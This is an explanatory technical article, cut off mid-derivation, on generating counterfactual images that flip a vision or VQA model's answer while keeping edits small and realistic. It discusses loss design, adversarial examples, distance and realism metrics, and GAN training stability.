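# Minimal-edit counterfactual images: the trade-off between changing a model's answer, keeping the edit small and keeping the image realistic

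## What a counterfactual image is and what is asked of it

A counterfactual image is an edited version of a photograph or scan for which a computer vision model gives a different answer than it gave for the original. People make such images to find out what the first answer depended on. In *Question-Conditioned Counterfactual Image Generation for VQA*, Pan, Goyal and Lee (2019) give the example of a photograph of a bus, which the model calls "yellow" when asked about its colour. They want a nearly identical picture for which the model answers "white". If the two pictures differ only in the paint on the bus, the first answer depended on the paint. An edit that changed the answer by recolouring the road markings instead would show that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image.

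A heat map is the more familiar way to explain an image model. It scores each pixel by how much it contributed to the output and lays the scores over the picture. On the bus photograph, the side panels would probably light up. This shows where the evidence is but not which property mattered, since a panel has a shape, a shine and perhaps some lettering as well as a colour. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A heat map can mark a region of an MRI scan, while a counterfactual can help a doctor see whether the tumour's shape, size or texture drove the diagnosis.

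An edited image can also expose a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives an example where the edit leaves the relevant object unchanged and makes a watermark more opaque, which suggests that the classifier relies on the watermark. A good heat map might also have caught this, because the watermark occupies a separate part of the image. Heat maps are less suited to distinguishing a tumour's texture from its shape, because both occupy the same area.

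### From pixels to an answer

To a computer a colour picture is a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, here on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, that turns the grid into one score $z_k$ for each possible label $k$. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

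The label with the highest probability is the model's answer.

A visual question answering (VQA) model takes an image and a plain-language question about it. *VQA* (2015), which introduced the dataset that Pan and colleagues used, treats this as classification too. The possible outputs are the 1,000 most frequent answers in the dataset, which cover 82.67% of all the answers people gave. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the question. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and further layers ending in a softmax produce a probability for each answer. Pan and colleagues set out to explain MLB, a model from *Hadamard Product for Low-rank Bilinear Pooling* (Kim, On and colleagues, 2016). MLB adds an attention step that uses the question to weight each cell of a grid over the image, and it also picks the most probable answer from a fixed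 set.

The answer depends on the question, so a useful edit must too. Pan and colleagues point out that recolouring a skateboard's wheel is an excellent counterfactual for a question about the wheel's colour but irrelevant to one about the deck.

Such edits can also test how much a VQA model relies on the image. In the 2015 experiments, a network that received only the question reached 50.39% accuracy on open-ended questions, against 57.75% for the best network that received both the question and the image. "Yellow" is a safe answer to "What color is the banana?" even without a picture. A correct "yellow" for a bus might likewise depend heavily on the usual answers to training questions about buses, and repainting the bus is a direct way to check.

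The loss used in training measures how wrong a model's output is. For classifiers, the usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. At $p = 0.9$ the loss is about 0.1, and at $p = 0.1$ it is 2.3. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each adjustable number increases. Training repeatedly computes the gradient for the weights and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

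With the weights frozen, the same calculation can instead give a gradient for the pixels, which shows the direction to change each pixel to make "yellow" less probable. Searching for a counterfactual with this gradient takes little compute, but most of the problems with counterfactual images also come from using it.

### The nearest input with a different output

The definition that most of this work builds on had nothing to do with pictures. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted to explain automated decisions to the people affected without describing the inside of the model. Their example is a refused loan: the applicant earned £30,000 a year, and with £45,000 the lender would have agreed. From philosophy they took the notion of the closest possible world, the smallest departure from the facts under which the outcome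 differs. Written as a problem for a computer, a counterfactual for the input $x$ is

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

where $f$ is the fixed model, $y'$ the different output and $d$ a distance. In practice they solve a softer version,

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \left(f(x') - y'\right)^2 + d(x, x')$$

in which $\lambda$ sets how much a wrong output costs relative to distance. The search finds an $x'$, raises $\lambda$, and runs again until the output is close enough to $y'$.

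The choice of $d$ determines which counterfactual the search returns. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for the nearest inputs with an average predicted grade. Under plain squared distance, one student's counterfactual raised the earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, which no student has. When they scaled each variable by its spread in the data, the grade average rose only to 2.9, and the exam score rose from 18.3 to 34.1. Without constraints on race, the search also returned fractional and negative values for it, though the data code it as 0 or 1. They concluded that a counterfactual must describe a possible world, and that this matters at least as much as closeness. They thought that nobody yet knew how to guarantee this for natural images.

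A counterfactual shows that the model's decision depends on the attributes it changes, but the decision may also depend on attributes it leaves unchanged. If repainting a bus flips the answer, for example, a different background might have flipped it too. This is one reason to offer several counterfactuals for the same input.

### Three demands

Pan and colleagues require an edited image to change the model's answer, differ minimally from the original and look realistic. Oueslati and colleagues call these properties validity, proximity and plausibility. Plainer names for them are flip, small edit and realism. Each property is worth little without the others.

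Suppose a model is asked the colour of a bus in a photograph and correctly answers "yellow". Replacing the photograph with an unrelated one of a white coach on a motorway flips the answer and keeps the image realistic, but everything in the image has changed, so nobody can tell what changed the answer. Returning an untouched copy keeps the edit as small as possible and the image realistic, but the answer is still "yellow". Adding a faint pattern of noise, calculated from the pixel gradient, changes the answer to "white" with a tiny edit, but the noise is too weak to see, so a person sees the same yellow bus in both pictures.

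The noisy copy is an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the phenomenon and gave it the name. They looked for the smallest change $r$ that produces a chosen label $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

This is the same as the search for a counterfactual, except for the last condition, which keeps pixel values within the valid range. Whether this makes counterfactuals and adversarial examples the same thing is disputed; Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that it does not. Szegedy and colleagues got the classifier AlexNet to label photographs of other things "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps in pixel value in an ordinary digital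 image.

Whether a change to an image alters a classifier's answer depends far more on the direction of the change than on its size. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right 51% of the time under random noise heavy enough to make the digits hard to read. Calculated changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found that a single step is often enough to change a classifier's answer. They take the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and move every pixel value by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the gradient's sign at that pixel. A step about the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image changed the answer of GoogLeNet, another image classifier. They explain the effect with a linear model. If the model has $n$ inputs and weights of average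 magnitude $m$, the step moves the output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$. Later researchers have offered rival explanations, but the effect persists. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes pairs of inputs that look identical to people and get different answers. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants an explanation, because the standard gradient methods for making image counterfactuals are prone to produce such pairs, as Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) note in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*.

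The noisy copy may fail the realism requirement even though it looks as good as the original photograph. Wachter and colleagues suggest informally that it lies slightly outside the data manifold, the small region of all possible pixel arrays that real images occupy. If they are right, an image can look realistic to a person and still be off the manifold, so detecting this requires more than looking at the image.

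### Generators and discriminators

*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) separates counterfactual methods that make simple edits, such as a shift in hue or contrast, from those that create the new image with a generative model, a network that outputs images. The second kind also needs a numerical measure of realism so that training can improve it.

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, supplied one by training two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. Both work on the same quantity:

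$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

The discriminator's updates raise the objective by pushing $D$ towards 1 on real images and towards 0 on generated ones, while the generator's updates lower it. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. Training alternates between a gradient step for the discriminator, on a batch of real and generated images, and one for the generator. The generator's gradient passes back through the discriminator, so it shows how changing each pixel would make a generated image more convincing.

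In theory, with networks of unlimited capacity, training ends when generated images have the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator $D$ outputs one half everywhere. In practice, the generator and discriminator have to improve at a similar pace. Early in training, when the generated images are poor, the discriminator rejects them so confidently that the generator's gradient nearly vanishes. "Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) therefore recommends a modified generator loss.

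A counterfactual generator starts from the original picture instead of from random numbers. The discriminator still checks only whether a picture resembles the real data in general. It doesn't compare the picture with the original, so the white coach on the motorway would fully pass this test.

### How researchers measure the results

The flip rate is the share of attempted edits that change the explained model's answer. Papers differ in which changes they count. Wachter and colleagues specify the new output in advance, whereas Pan and colleagues accept any answer other than the original, which is easier to achieve.

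For edit size the simplest measures compare pixel values. The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences, and the L2 distance is the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$L_1 = \sum_i |x_i - x'_i|, \qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)^2}$$

Squaring penalises large changes heavily and small ones lightly, so a search under L2 tends to make small changes to many values, while one under L1 tends to leave most values untouched.

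Suppose the bus fills a fifth of a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which holds 150,528 values, and that turning it from yellow to white means raising the blue value of each of its pixels by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The L2 distance is then about 60 and the L1 distance about 6,000. Moving every value in the picture by one step out of 255, which nobody would notice, gives an L2 distance of about 1.5 and an L1 distance of about 590. The invisible noise is therefore the smaller edit by both measures, by a factor of about forty in L2 and ten in L1.

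Pixel distances also match human judgement poorly. Blurring a picture changes it a lot to the eye and only a little in L2, as Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, point out. Their alternative, LPIPS, passes both pictures through a trained classification network and compares what the layers compute:

$$\text{LPIPS}(x, x') = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_{p} \left\| w_l \odot \left(a_{l,p} - b_{l,p}\right) \right\|_2^2$$

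$a_{l,p}$ is the normalised list of features that layer $l$ computes at position $p$ for the original $x$, and $b_{l,p}$ is the same for the edited picture $x'$. $N_l$ is the number of positions in the layer, $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and the weights $w_l$ come from fitting the measure to human judgements. To test the measure, Zhang and colleagues showed people an image patch and two distorted versions and asked which version was closer. The patches were only 64 by 64 pixels, so that the meaning of the scene would play little part. L2 matched people's choices 63.2% of the time. Distances from three standard networks, even before the fitting, matched them between 67.0% and 68.9% of the time, which closes up to about half the gap between L2 and the 73.9% rate at which people agreed with one another.

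LPIPS may rate an adversarial edit as larger than it looks, because it measures distance between network features. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had noted four years earlier that such a distance cannot faithfully represent perceptual distance if two images that look identical are assigned to different classes.

Realism is usually scored with the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). It runs a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception, a trained classifier, and records the mean $m$ and the covariance $C$ of the features in each set:

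$$\text{FID} = \|m - m_w\|_2^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscript $w$ marks the real images, and lower values mean that the two sets are more alike. In the paper's tests, FID rose steadily as the researchers added noise, blur or black rectangles to the pictures. FID compares whole sets, so it can't measure how realistic a single image is. Most of each counterfactual image is copied from a real one, so the two sets resemble each other even when the edits look bad. Oueslati and colleagues therefore report a variant, sFID, which splits the samples into subsets before comparing them.

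## How a generator is trained on three losses at once

The search that Wachter and colleagues proposed starts afresh for every input. Pan and colleagues instead train a generator once, on many images, and it then produces each edited image in a single pass. Once trained, a generator is faster than a search. In *Fast Real-time Counterfactual Explanations*, Zhao (2020) measured about 201 images per second for a generator of this kind, against 63 for a method that runs a gradient search on each image. The drawback is that one network, trained with one set of loss weights, has to serve every image, whereas a search can raise the weight on changing the answer for a difficult image until the model's answer changes.

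### The objective and one training step

The generator $G$ takes an image $I$, a question $Q$ and the old answer $A$, and returns the edited image $I'$. Training adjusts its weights to lower a sum:

$$L_G = \lambda_{\text{pred}} L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_{\text{dist}} L_{\text{dist}} + \lambda_{\text{disc}} L_{\text{disc}}$$

The prediction loss $L_{\text{pred}}$ falls as the explained model's output moves away from its original answer. The distance loss $L_{\text{dist}}$ grows with the size of the edit, and the discriminator loss $L_{\text{disc}}$ grows as the discriminator rates the image more likely to be fake. Each $\lambda$ is a loss weight. Pan and colleagues describe the losses in words and give no values for the weights. The first two terms are still the standard starting point outside image generation. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*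 (2026) gives the usual objective as a classification loss, mostly cross-entropy, traded off against an L1 or L2 distance by a single weight.

Pan and colleagues use a generator called LingUNet, which shrinks the image to a small grid of features and expands it again. The question and the old answer set the weights of some of the filters it uses to do this. The answer is given as the list of weights the explained model uses to compute that answer's score, so the generator gets a fairly direct description of what it has to undo.

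One training step runs as follows.

1. The generator takes a batch of images with their questions and answers and outputs an edited version of each image.
2. The explained model, whose weights stay frozen throughout, answers each question again from the edited image. Its output probabilities give the prediction loss.
3. A comparison of each edited image with its original gives the distance loss.
4. The discriminator outputs the probability that each edited image is real, which gives the discriminator loss.
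5. The program computes the gradient of the weighted sum for every pixel of the edited images, carries it back through the generator and shifts the generator's weights a little. The explained model and the discriminator pass the gradient along without changing.
6. The discriminator gets its own update, on a mixture of real and edited images, while the generator stays fixed.

Goodfellow and colleagues put the discriminator's update first and made one for each generator update. As the two alternate, the order matters little.

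Step 5 combines the three losses. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each loss has a gradient of 150,528 numbers, one per pixel value, and only the weighted sum of these gradients reaches the generator. If more blue at some pixel would lower the prediction loss but raise the distance loss, the two gradients have opposite signs there, and their weighted difference determines how they change the generator's weights.

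A loss weight therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the units of its loss. For example, repainting the yellow bus white in the previous section had an L2 distance of about 60, while invisible noise of one step in 255 had a distance of about 1.5. Suppose that both edits lower the probability of "yellow" from 99% to 1%, that the prediction loss is the logarithm of that probability, and that its weight is 1.

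| Edited image | L2 distance | Prediction loss | Sum, distance weight 1 | Sum, distance weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched copy | 0 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Invisible noise | 1.5 | −4.61 | −3.1 | −4.59 |
| White bus | 60.1 | −4.61 | 55.5 | −4.00 |

A lower loss is better, so with a distance weight of 1 the noise ranks above the white bus, which does far worse than no edit. To reverse the order, the discriminator loss would have to be 58.6 higher for the noise than for the white bus. If that loss is $-\log D$ with a weight of 1, and the discriminator gives the white bus a probability of one half, it would have to give the noise a probability of about $10^{-26}$. With a distance weight of 0.01, the gap shrinks to 0.59, and any probability below 28% for the noise reverses the order. Pan and colleagues used similar reasoning when they planned to train a better discriminator so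 that they could loosen the L2 loss.

The convention for measuring distance matters as much as the weight. A program that squares the differences and averages them over all pixel values would give the white bus a distance of 0.024 instead of 60. Zhao's objective has five terms, all with a weight of 1, but those weights would not carry over to a model that measures distance differently.

### The prediction loss

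Pan and colleagues take the cross-entropy on the old answer $a$ and reverse its sign, which leaves $L_{\text{pred}} = \log p_a$. Its gradient follows from the softmax formula. Writing $z_a$ for the old answer's score before the softmax, which the field calls a logit,

$$\log p_a = z_a - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_a}{\partial z_a} = 1 - \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = 1 - p_a$$

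Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the old answer's logit down with a strength of $1 - p_a$. The push is 0.01 when the explained model gives "yellow" a probability of 99%, and 0.99 when that probability has fallen to 1%. A counterfactual needs roughly the reverse, with a strong push until the answer changes and little afterwards. The logarithm also has no lower limit, so making the old answer less probable always lowers the loss further.

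This loss can give almost no gradient at the start. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) examines gradient attacks that use the same loss. One classifier of small photographs produced such extreme logits that almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, and the attack failed. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which changes none of the classifier's answers, made the attack much more effective. With this loss, then, a counterfactual may be hard to find simply because the explained model's confidence is very high, even if its decision would be easy to change.

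Pan and colleagues' loss has a practical advantage when there are a thousand possible answers, many of them absurd for a given question, because nobody has to choose a new one. The gradient on every other logit $z_j$ is $-p_j$, so training pushes each of those logits up in proportion to its answer's current probability, and pushes the runner-up's most.

Zhao lets the user choose a new answer $t$ and applies cross-entropy to it, $-\log p_t$. This loss pushes up the new answer's logit with strength $1 - p_t$, which is nearly 1 while the new answer is improbable and shrinks as $p_t$ rises. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) treats this weakening as a defect because it studies attacks meant to carry over to other classifiers, which need a large lead for the chosen label. The weakening is useful for a counterfactual, but it comes rather late, since at $p_t = 0.6$ the answer has already flipped and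 the push is still 0.4.

A loss that specifies a target class can still give a weak gradient at the start of training. *CounteRGAN* (Nemirovsky, Thiebaut and colleagues, 2021) uses $\log(1 - p_t)$. If $p_t$ comes from a softmax, the gradient with respect to the new answer's logit has magnitude $p_t$, so it is as weak at the start as in Pan and colleagues' version.

A margin loss deals with the other end of the process. Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, define it for two classes as

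$$L_{\text{pred}} = \max(0.5 + \epsilon - p_t,\; 0)$$

Once the new answer's probability exceeds one half by the small margin $\epsilon$, the loss and its gradient are both zero, so only the other terms act on the image. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) similarly notes that, with a related loss, after the flip the search simply minimises the distance to the original.

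But before the flip, the push of this loss is $p_t(1 - p_t)$, which is only about 0.01 when the new answer has a probability of 1%. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) encountered this problem when they compared seven prediction losses for making adversarial examples. They found that the target's logit rises roughly linearly between an original image and an adversarial one, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve, flat at first and then steep. A weight large enough to get the search moving on the flat part is far too large on the steep part, where the prediction loss overwhelms the distance term. The weight they needed for the probability margin averaged about a million.

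Their remedy was to put the margin on the logits:

$$L_{\text{pred}} = \max\left(\max_{j \neq t} z_j - z_t,\; 0\right)$$

The loss's gradient on the new answer's logit has magnitude 1 until the model's answer changes and 0 afterwards. In the "average case" on handwritten digits, this loss found an adversarial example every time, at a mean L2 distance of 3.47. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but at a mean distance of 4.35. The probability margin succeeded only 55% of the time.

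The numbers below compare the losses for a model with two possible answers. Each is the size of the loss's gradient with respect to either logit, with $\epsilon = 0.05$.

| Prediction loss | Old answer at 99% | Old answer at 60% | Old answer at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated cross-entropy on the old answer | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Cross-entropy on the new answer | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Margin on the probability | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0 |
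| Margin on the logits | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On this arithmetic, the logit margin looks like the best choice for a counterfactual generator and negated cross-entropy the worst. The direct evidence is weaker. Wielopolski and colleagues replaced their probability margin with cross-entropy on seven tabular datasets and changed nothing else in their method. The margin gave smaller edits on all seven, at almost the same flip rate. The L1 distance was 0.37 instead of 0.97 on law students' records, for example, and 8.27 instead of 12.67 on digits reduced to 64 numbers.

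The weight also needed less careful tuning. On a toy dataset, raising the joint weight on the flip and plausibility terms from 2 to 1,000 increased the L1 distance only from 0.43 to 0.45, while on the law data it rose from 0.28 to 0.38. In all of these tests, the model being explained was a logistic regression, which is very simple, and each input had its own search. I can only guess how much a margin would help a generator of photographs, but I would be surprised if it didn't help.

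### The distance loss

The gradients explain why L2 allows many small changes and L1 does not. Under squared L2, the pull on a pixel value back towards the original is twice the size of its change, so it is strong for a value that has moved by 0.6 and almost zero for one that has moved by 0.01. Under L1, the pull is the same however far the value has moved, so small changes that do little to reduce the other losses disappear. Changing one value by 0.6 gives a squared L2 distance of 0.36, while spreading the same total change evenly over sixty values gives 0.006. The L1 distance is 0.6 in both cases.

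Pan and colleagues write their L2 loss without the square, so its gradient has a length of 1 however small the edit is. An edit can start only if the weighted push from the other two losses exceeds this constant pull toward the original. With negated cross-entropy and a confident model, the push may stay too weak, and the generator keeps copying the original. The squared loss has no such threshold because its pull is zero at the original.

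Zhao applies an L1 penalty to the change and reports that without it the generator tends to alter the whole image. He worries that, in the extreme case, the generator could erase the original and draw a fresh example of the new class, which would explain nothing. A second term guards against this by having the generator edit the changed image back to its old class and comparing the result with the original.

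None of these distances distinguishes the bus from the road. A masked penalty does, by multiplying each pixel's difference by $1 - M$, where the mask $M$ is close to 1 in regions that the edit may change:

$$L_{\text{dist}} = \left\| (1 - M) \odot (I - I') \right\|_2^2$$

*COIN* (Boukhers, Hartmann and Jürjens, 2022) takes the mask from the explained model's own attention. The penalty is zero where $M$ is 1, so it does not discourage large changes of shape there. How well the penalty works therefore depends on the quality of the mask.

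### The discriminator loss

The discriminator trains as in any generative adversarial network (GAN), with edited images in place of images made from random numbers. The generator could minimise $\log(1 - D(I'))$, which the discriminator tries to maximise, but *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) says that this version is mostly of interest for theory. Its gradient with respect to the discriminator's logit has magnitude $D(I')$, which is only 0.01 when the discriminator gives an edited image a 1% chance of being real. The prediction loss has the same problem, and the same kind of fix works here. Goodfellow and colleagues recommend minimising $-\log D(I')$ instead, which has a gradient of magnitude $1 - D(I')$, or 0.99 in the same case.

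Goodfellow and colleagues also prove what the discriminator loss measures. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ are the distributions of real and generated images. Putting this back into the objective leaves

$$-\log 4 + 2\, \text{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. A generator that returned every photograph unchanged would reach this minimum, and so would one that swapped each photograph for another from the same collection. Nemirovsky and colleagues note that their generator would learn only to copy if trained on the adversarial term alone.

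Comparing whole sets of images can penalize a good edit. If yellow buses are common in the data and the generator turns them all white, the edited set contains too many white buses, and the discriminator can use that surplus to tell edited images from real ones, even if each bus looks convincing. *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024) reduces this problem by giving the discriminator a class label as well as the image. Real images are labeled with the class that the explained model assigns to them, and counterfactual images with the opposite class, so the discriminator compares counterfactuals with real images of the new class.

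A discriminator can also receive an input and output together. *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) describes this for tasks such as colouring a sketch, where the discriminator estimates whether the two form a genuine pair. Training it requires genuine pairs, but nobody has photographs of the same street with the same bus in two colours. Pan and colleagues name the lack of target images as a difficulty of their task.

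### The same trade-off in latent space

Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, keep the weighted sum but train neither a counterfactual generator nor a discriminator. Their method, PLACE, starts from an autoencoder, a pair of networks of which one compresses an image $x$ into a latent code $z$ and the other rebuilds the image from the code. PLACE searches for a new code $z'$, and the decoder turns it into the edited image $\tilde{x}$. The search minimises

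$$\lambda_{\text{dec}} \max(0.5 + \epsilon - p_t, 0) + \lambda_{\text{dist}} \|z - z'\|_2 - \lambda_{\text{plaus}} \log p_F(z' \mid t) + \lambda_{\text{perc}}\, \text{LPIPS}(x, \tilde{x})$$

The first term is Wielopolski and colleagues' margin loss. The second measures the size of the edit between the codes, and the fourth measures it between the images. The third replaces the discriminator with a normalizing flow, a network made of reversible steps that turns complicated data into a simple bell-shaped distribution and can therefore calculate how probable a given code is for class $t$. All the networks stay frozen during the search, which avoids the instability of training two networks against each other, but every image needs a separate search.

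For photographs of faces, where the edit adds or removes a smile, the weights on the margin, code distance and plausibility terms were 1,000, 1 and 2. For handwritten digits, they were 10, 1 and 10. The paper doesn't explain the weight of 1,000, but it is consistent with Carlini and Wagner's finding that a margin on probabilities needs a very large weight to begin having an effect. Such a large weight is also less harmful here than it would be with cross-entropy, because the margin term drops to zero once the model's answer changes.

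Lenkiewicz and colleagues compared PLACE with two earlier searches in latent space, REVISE and CLARITY. All three flipped every answer. On faces, PLACE had the best LPIPS, 0.21 against 0.244 for CLARITY, while CLARITY had the better FID, 105 against 124. REVISE had the highest log density of the three, −1,909 against −1,951 for PLACE, but by far the worst FID (443) and LPIPS (0.952). A code can evidently be probable according to the flow and still decode to a poor image, which is a difficulty for the whole approach. On digits, PLACE did have the highest density, but its edits were somewhat larger, with an L2 distance of 16.0 against about 13.8 for the other two methods.

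### Keeping the training stable

A generator with random initial weights outputs noise, which the discriminator easily rejects and for which the explained model's answer is not useful. Pan and colleagues therefore first train LingUNet on the L2 loss alone, until it can reproduce its input. They then add the questions, the answers and the other two losses, and train for six passes through the data. This second stage starts from realistic images, but they are copies of the input. The explained model is still confident on these copies, and negated cross-entropy has its weakest gradient when the model is confident, so the warm-up makes it harder for that loss to start changing the answer.

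Zhao and Nemirovsky and colleagues get a similar starting point by construction. Their generators output a residual, an array of changes to add to the input:

$$I' = I + G(I)$$

A residual of zero copies the input exactly, so the network never has to learn to redraw the background, and the distance loss can act directly on the network's output. Zhao adds that people can read the residual as an explanation. On a digit, it shows which strokes to erase and which to add. Nemirovsky and colleagues use residuals mainly to counter mode collapse, in which a generator returns much the same image whatever input it receives. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) attributes mode collapse to the discriminator scoring each image separately, which leaves nothing in the gradient to keep the generator's outputs different from one another.

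Soft labels are meant to make the discriminator less overconfident. Salimans and colleagues train it towards a target such as 0.9, instead of 1, for real images and keep the target for generated images at 0. The best possible discriminator then never outputs more than 0.9. *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) says this keeps the discriminator from shrinking the generator's gradients. Salimans and colleagues soften only the real labels because a target above 0 for generated images would raise the discriminator's output where there are generated images but no real ones, which would weaken the pressure to move those images towards the data.

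Gradients can also become too large. Gradient clipping caps their size so that one unusual batch can't change the weights too much. Pan and colleagues use it, but Boukhers and colleagues object that it takes a lot of trial and error to tune, and replace it with spectral normalization. This divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. If every layer then stretches distances by a factor of at most 1, two images a distance $r$ apart can differ by at most about $r$ in the discriminator's logit.

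That limit also affects counterfactuals. The invisible noise on the bus has a distance of 1.5, so if the original gets a probability of 50%, the noisy copy can't get less than about 18%. This is still under the 28% required in the earlier example, but not by much. With a larger distance weight, the discriminator could not make up the difference.

A patch discriminator scores how realistic each small square of an image is and averages the scores. Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* because L1 and L2 losses get the coarse layout right but leave images blurry, so the discriminator only needs to handle fine detail. It has fewer weights than a full-image discriminator and works on images of any size. It treats pixels more than one patch apart as independent, so it is in effect a test of texture. It should catch smears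 and checkerboard patterns but would probably miss a bus with one wheel twice the size of the other. Averaging also dilutes the effect of a flaw that touches only a few patches.

### Symptoms of a bad balance

Pan and colleagues report four kinds of failure. Questions about anything other than colour produced no significant edit, and some answers flipped without any visible change to the image. Dog faces appeared in the images before the discriminator had been tuned much. In one image, the generator recoloured a woman's shirt as well as the man's shirt that the question was about. Each failure probably reflects an imbalance among the three losses, although a poor mask or a generator that is too small can cause some of the same failures.

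| Symptom | Likely imbalance | How it comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the original | Distance loss too strong, or prediction loss too weak at the start | The pull back to the original exceeds the push on a confident model's answer |
| Invisible noise that flips the answer | Prediction and distance losses both strong, discriminator loss too weak | Noise is the cheapest flip, and the discriminator adds too little to its cost |
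| Pasted textures, such as dog faces | Prediction loss too strong for the discriminator loss | Features that sway the explained model gain more than their odd appearance costs |
| Over-editing of other objects or the whole image | Distance loss too weak outside the relevant region, or prediction loss still active after the flip | Extra changes keep lowering the prediction loss and cost little |

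## Why the three aims conflict: the theory

Adjusting the loss weights can fix some of the failures in that table, but the three aims conflict even with the best weights. A model simple enough to solve by hand shows why.

### The shortest edit that flips the answer

Suppose a model chooses between "yellow" and "white" with a single score:

$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

Here $x$ is the list of pixel values, $w$ holds one weight for each of them and $b$ is a constant. The model answers "yellow" when the score is positive, and a score of 4.6 corresponds to a probability of 99%. An edit $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. Among edits of equal L2 length, the one pointing directly against $w$ lowers the score most, so the shortest edit that takes the score to zero is

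$$\delta^{*} = -\frac{s}{\|w\|^2}\, w, \qquad \|\delta^{*}\| = \frac{|s|}{\|w\|}$$

If the shortest edit has length 1 and the weights on all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 image are equally large, the edit changes every value by $1/\sqrt{150528}$, or about 0.0026. That is less than one grey level (1/255), so nobody would see the difference.

Recolouring a patch of 50 by 50 pixels by 0.4 in each colour channel is an edit that a person would notice. It changes 7,500 values, so its squared length is 7,500 × 0.16 = 1,200 and its length is about 34.6. If the recolouring and the noise both only just flip the answer, the recolouring's squared length is 1,200 times that of the noise. It has to be this long because it points almost at right angles to $w$ (the angle is 88.3 degrees), so most of its length does not affect the score.

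The L1 distance narrows this gap but doesn't close it, as with the repainted bus in the first section. If the weights are uneven, the smallest edit under L1 that changes the answer pushes the few values with the largest weights to their limits. This produces scattered strong dots, which are easier to see than faint noise but look no more like a white bus.

Real image models are not linear, but the formula describes them fairly well close to an image, with the gradient in place of $w$. The distance to the nearest decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes, is also short in practice. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) points out that an adversarial example near an image implies that a decision boundary passes very close to that image.

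### One loss weight for every image

Now let the score itself be the prediction loss and add the squared distance with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\delta} \; s + w \cdot \delta + \lambda \|\delta\|^2$$

At the minimum the gradient $w + 2\lambda\delta$ is zero, so $\delta = -w/(2\lambda)$ and the edit has length $\|w\|/(2\lambda)$. The original score doesn't appear in this result. Every image gets an edit of the same length, however confident the model was. The new score is $s - \|w\|^2/(2\lambda)$, which is negative only if

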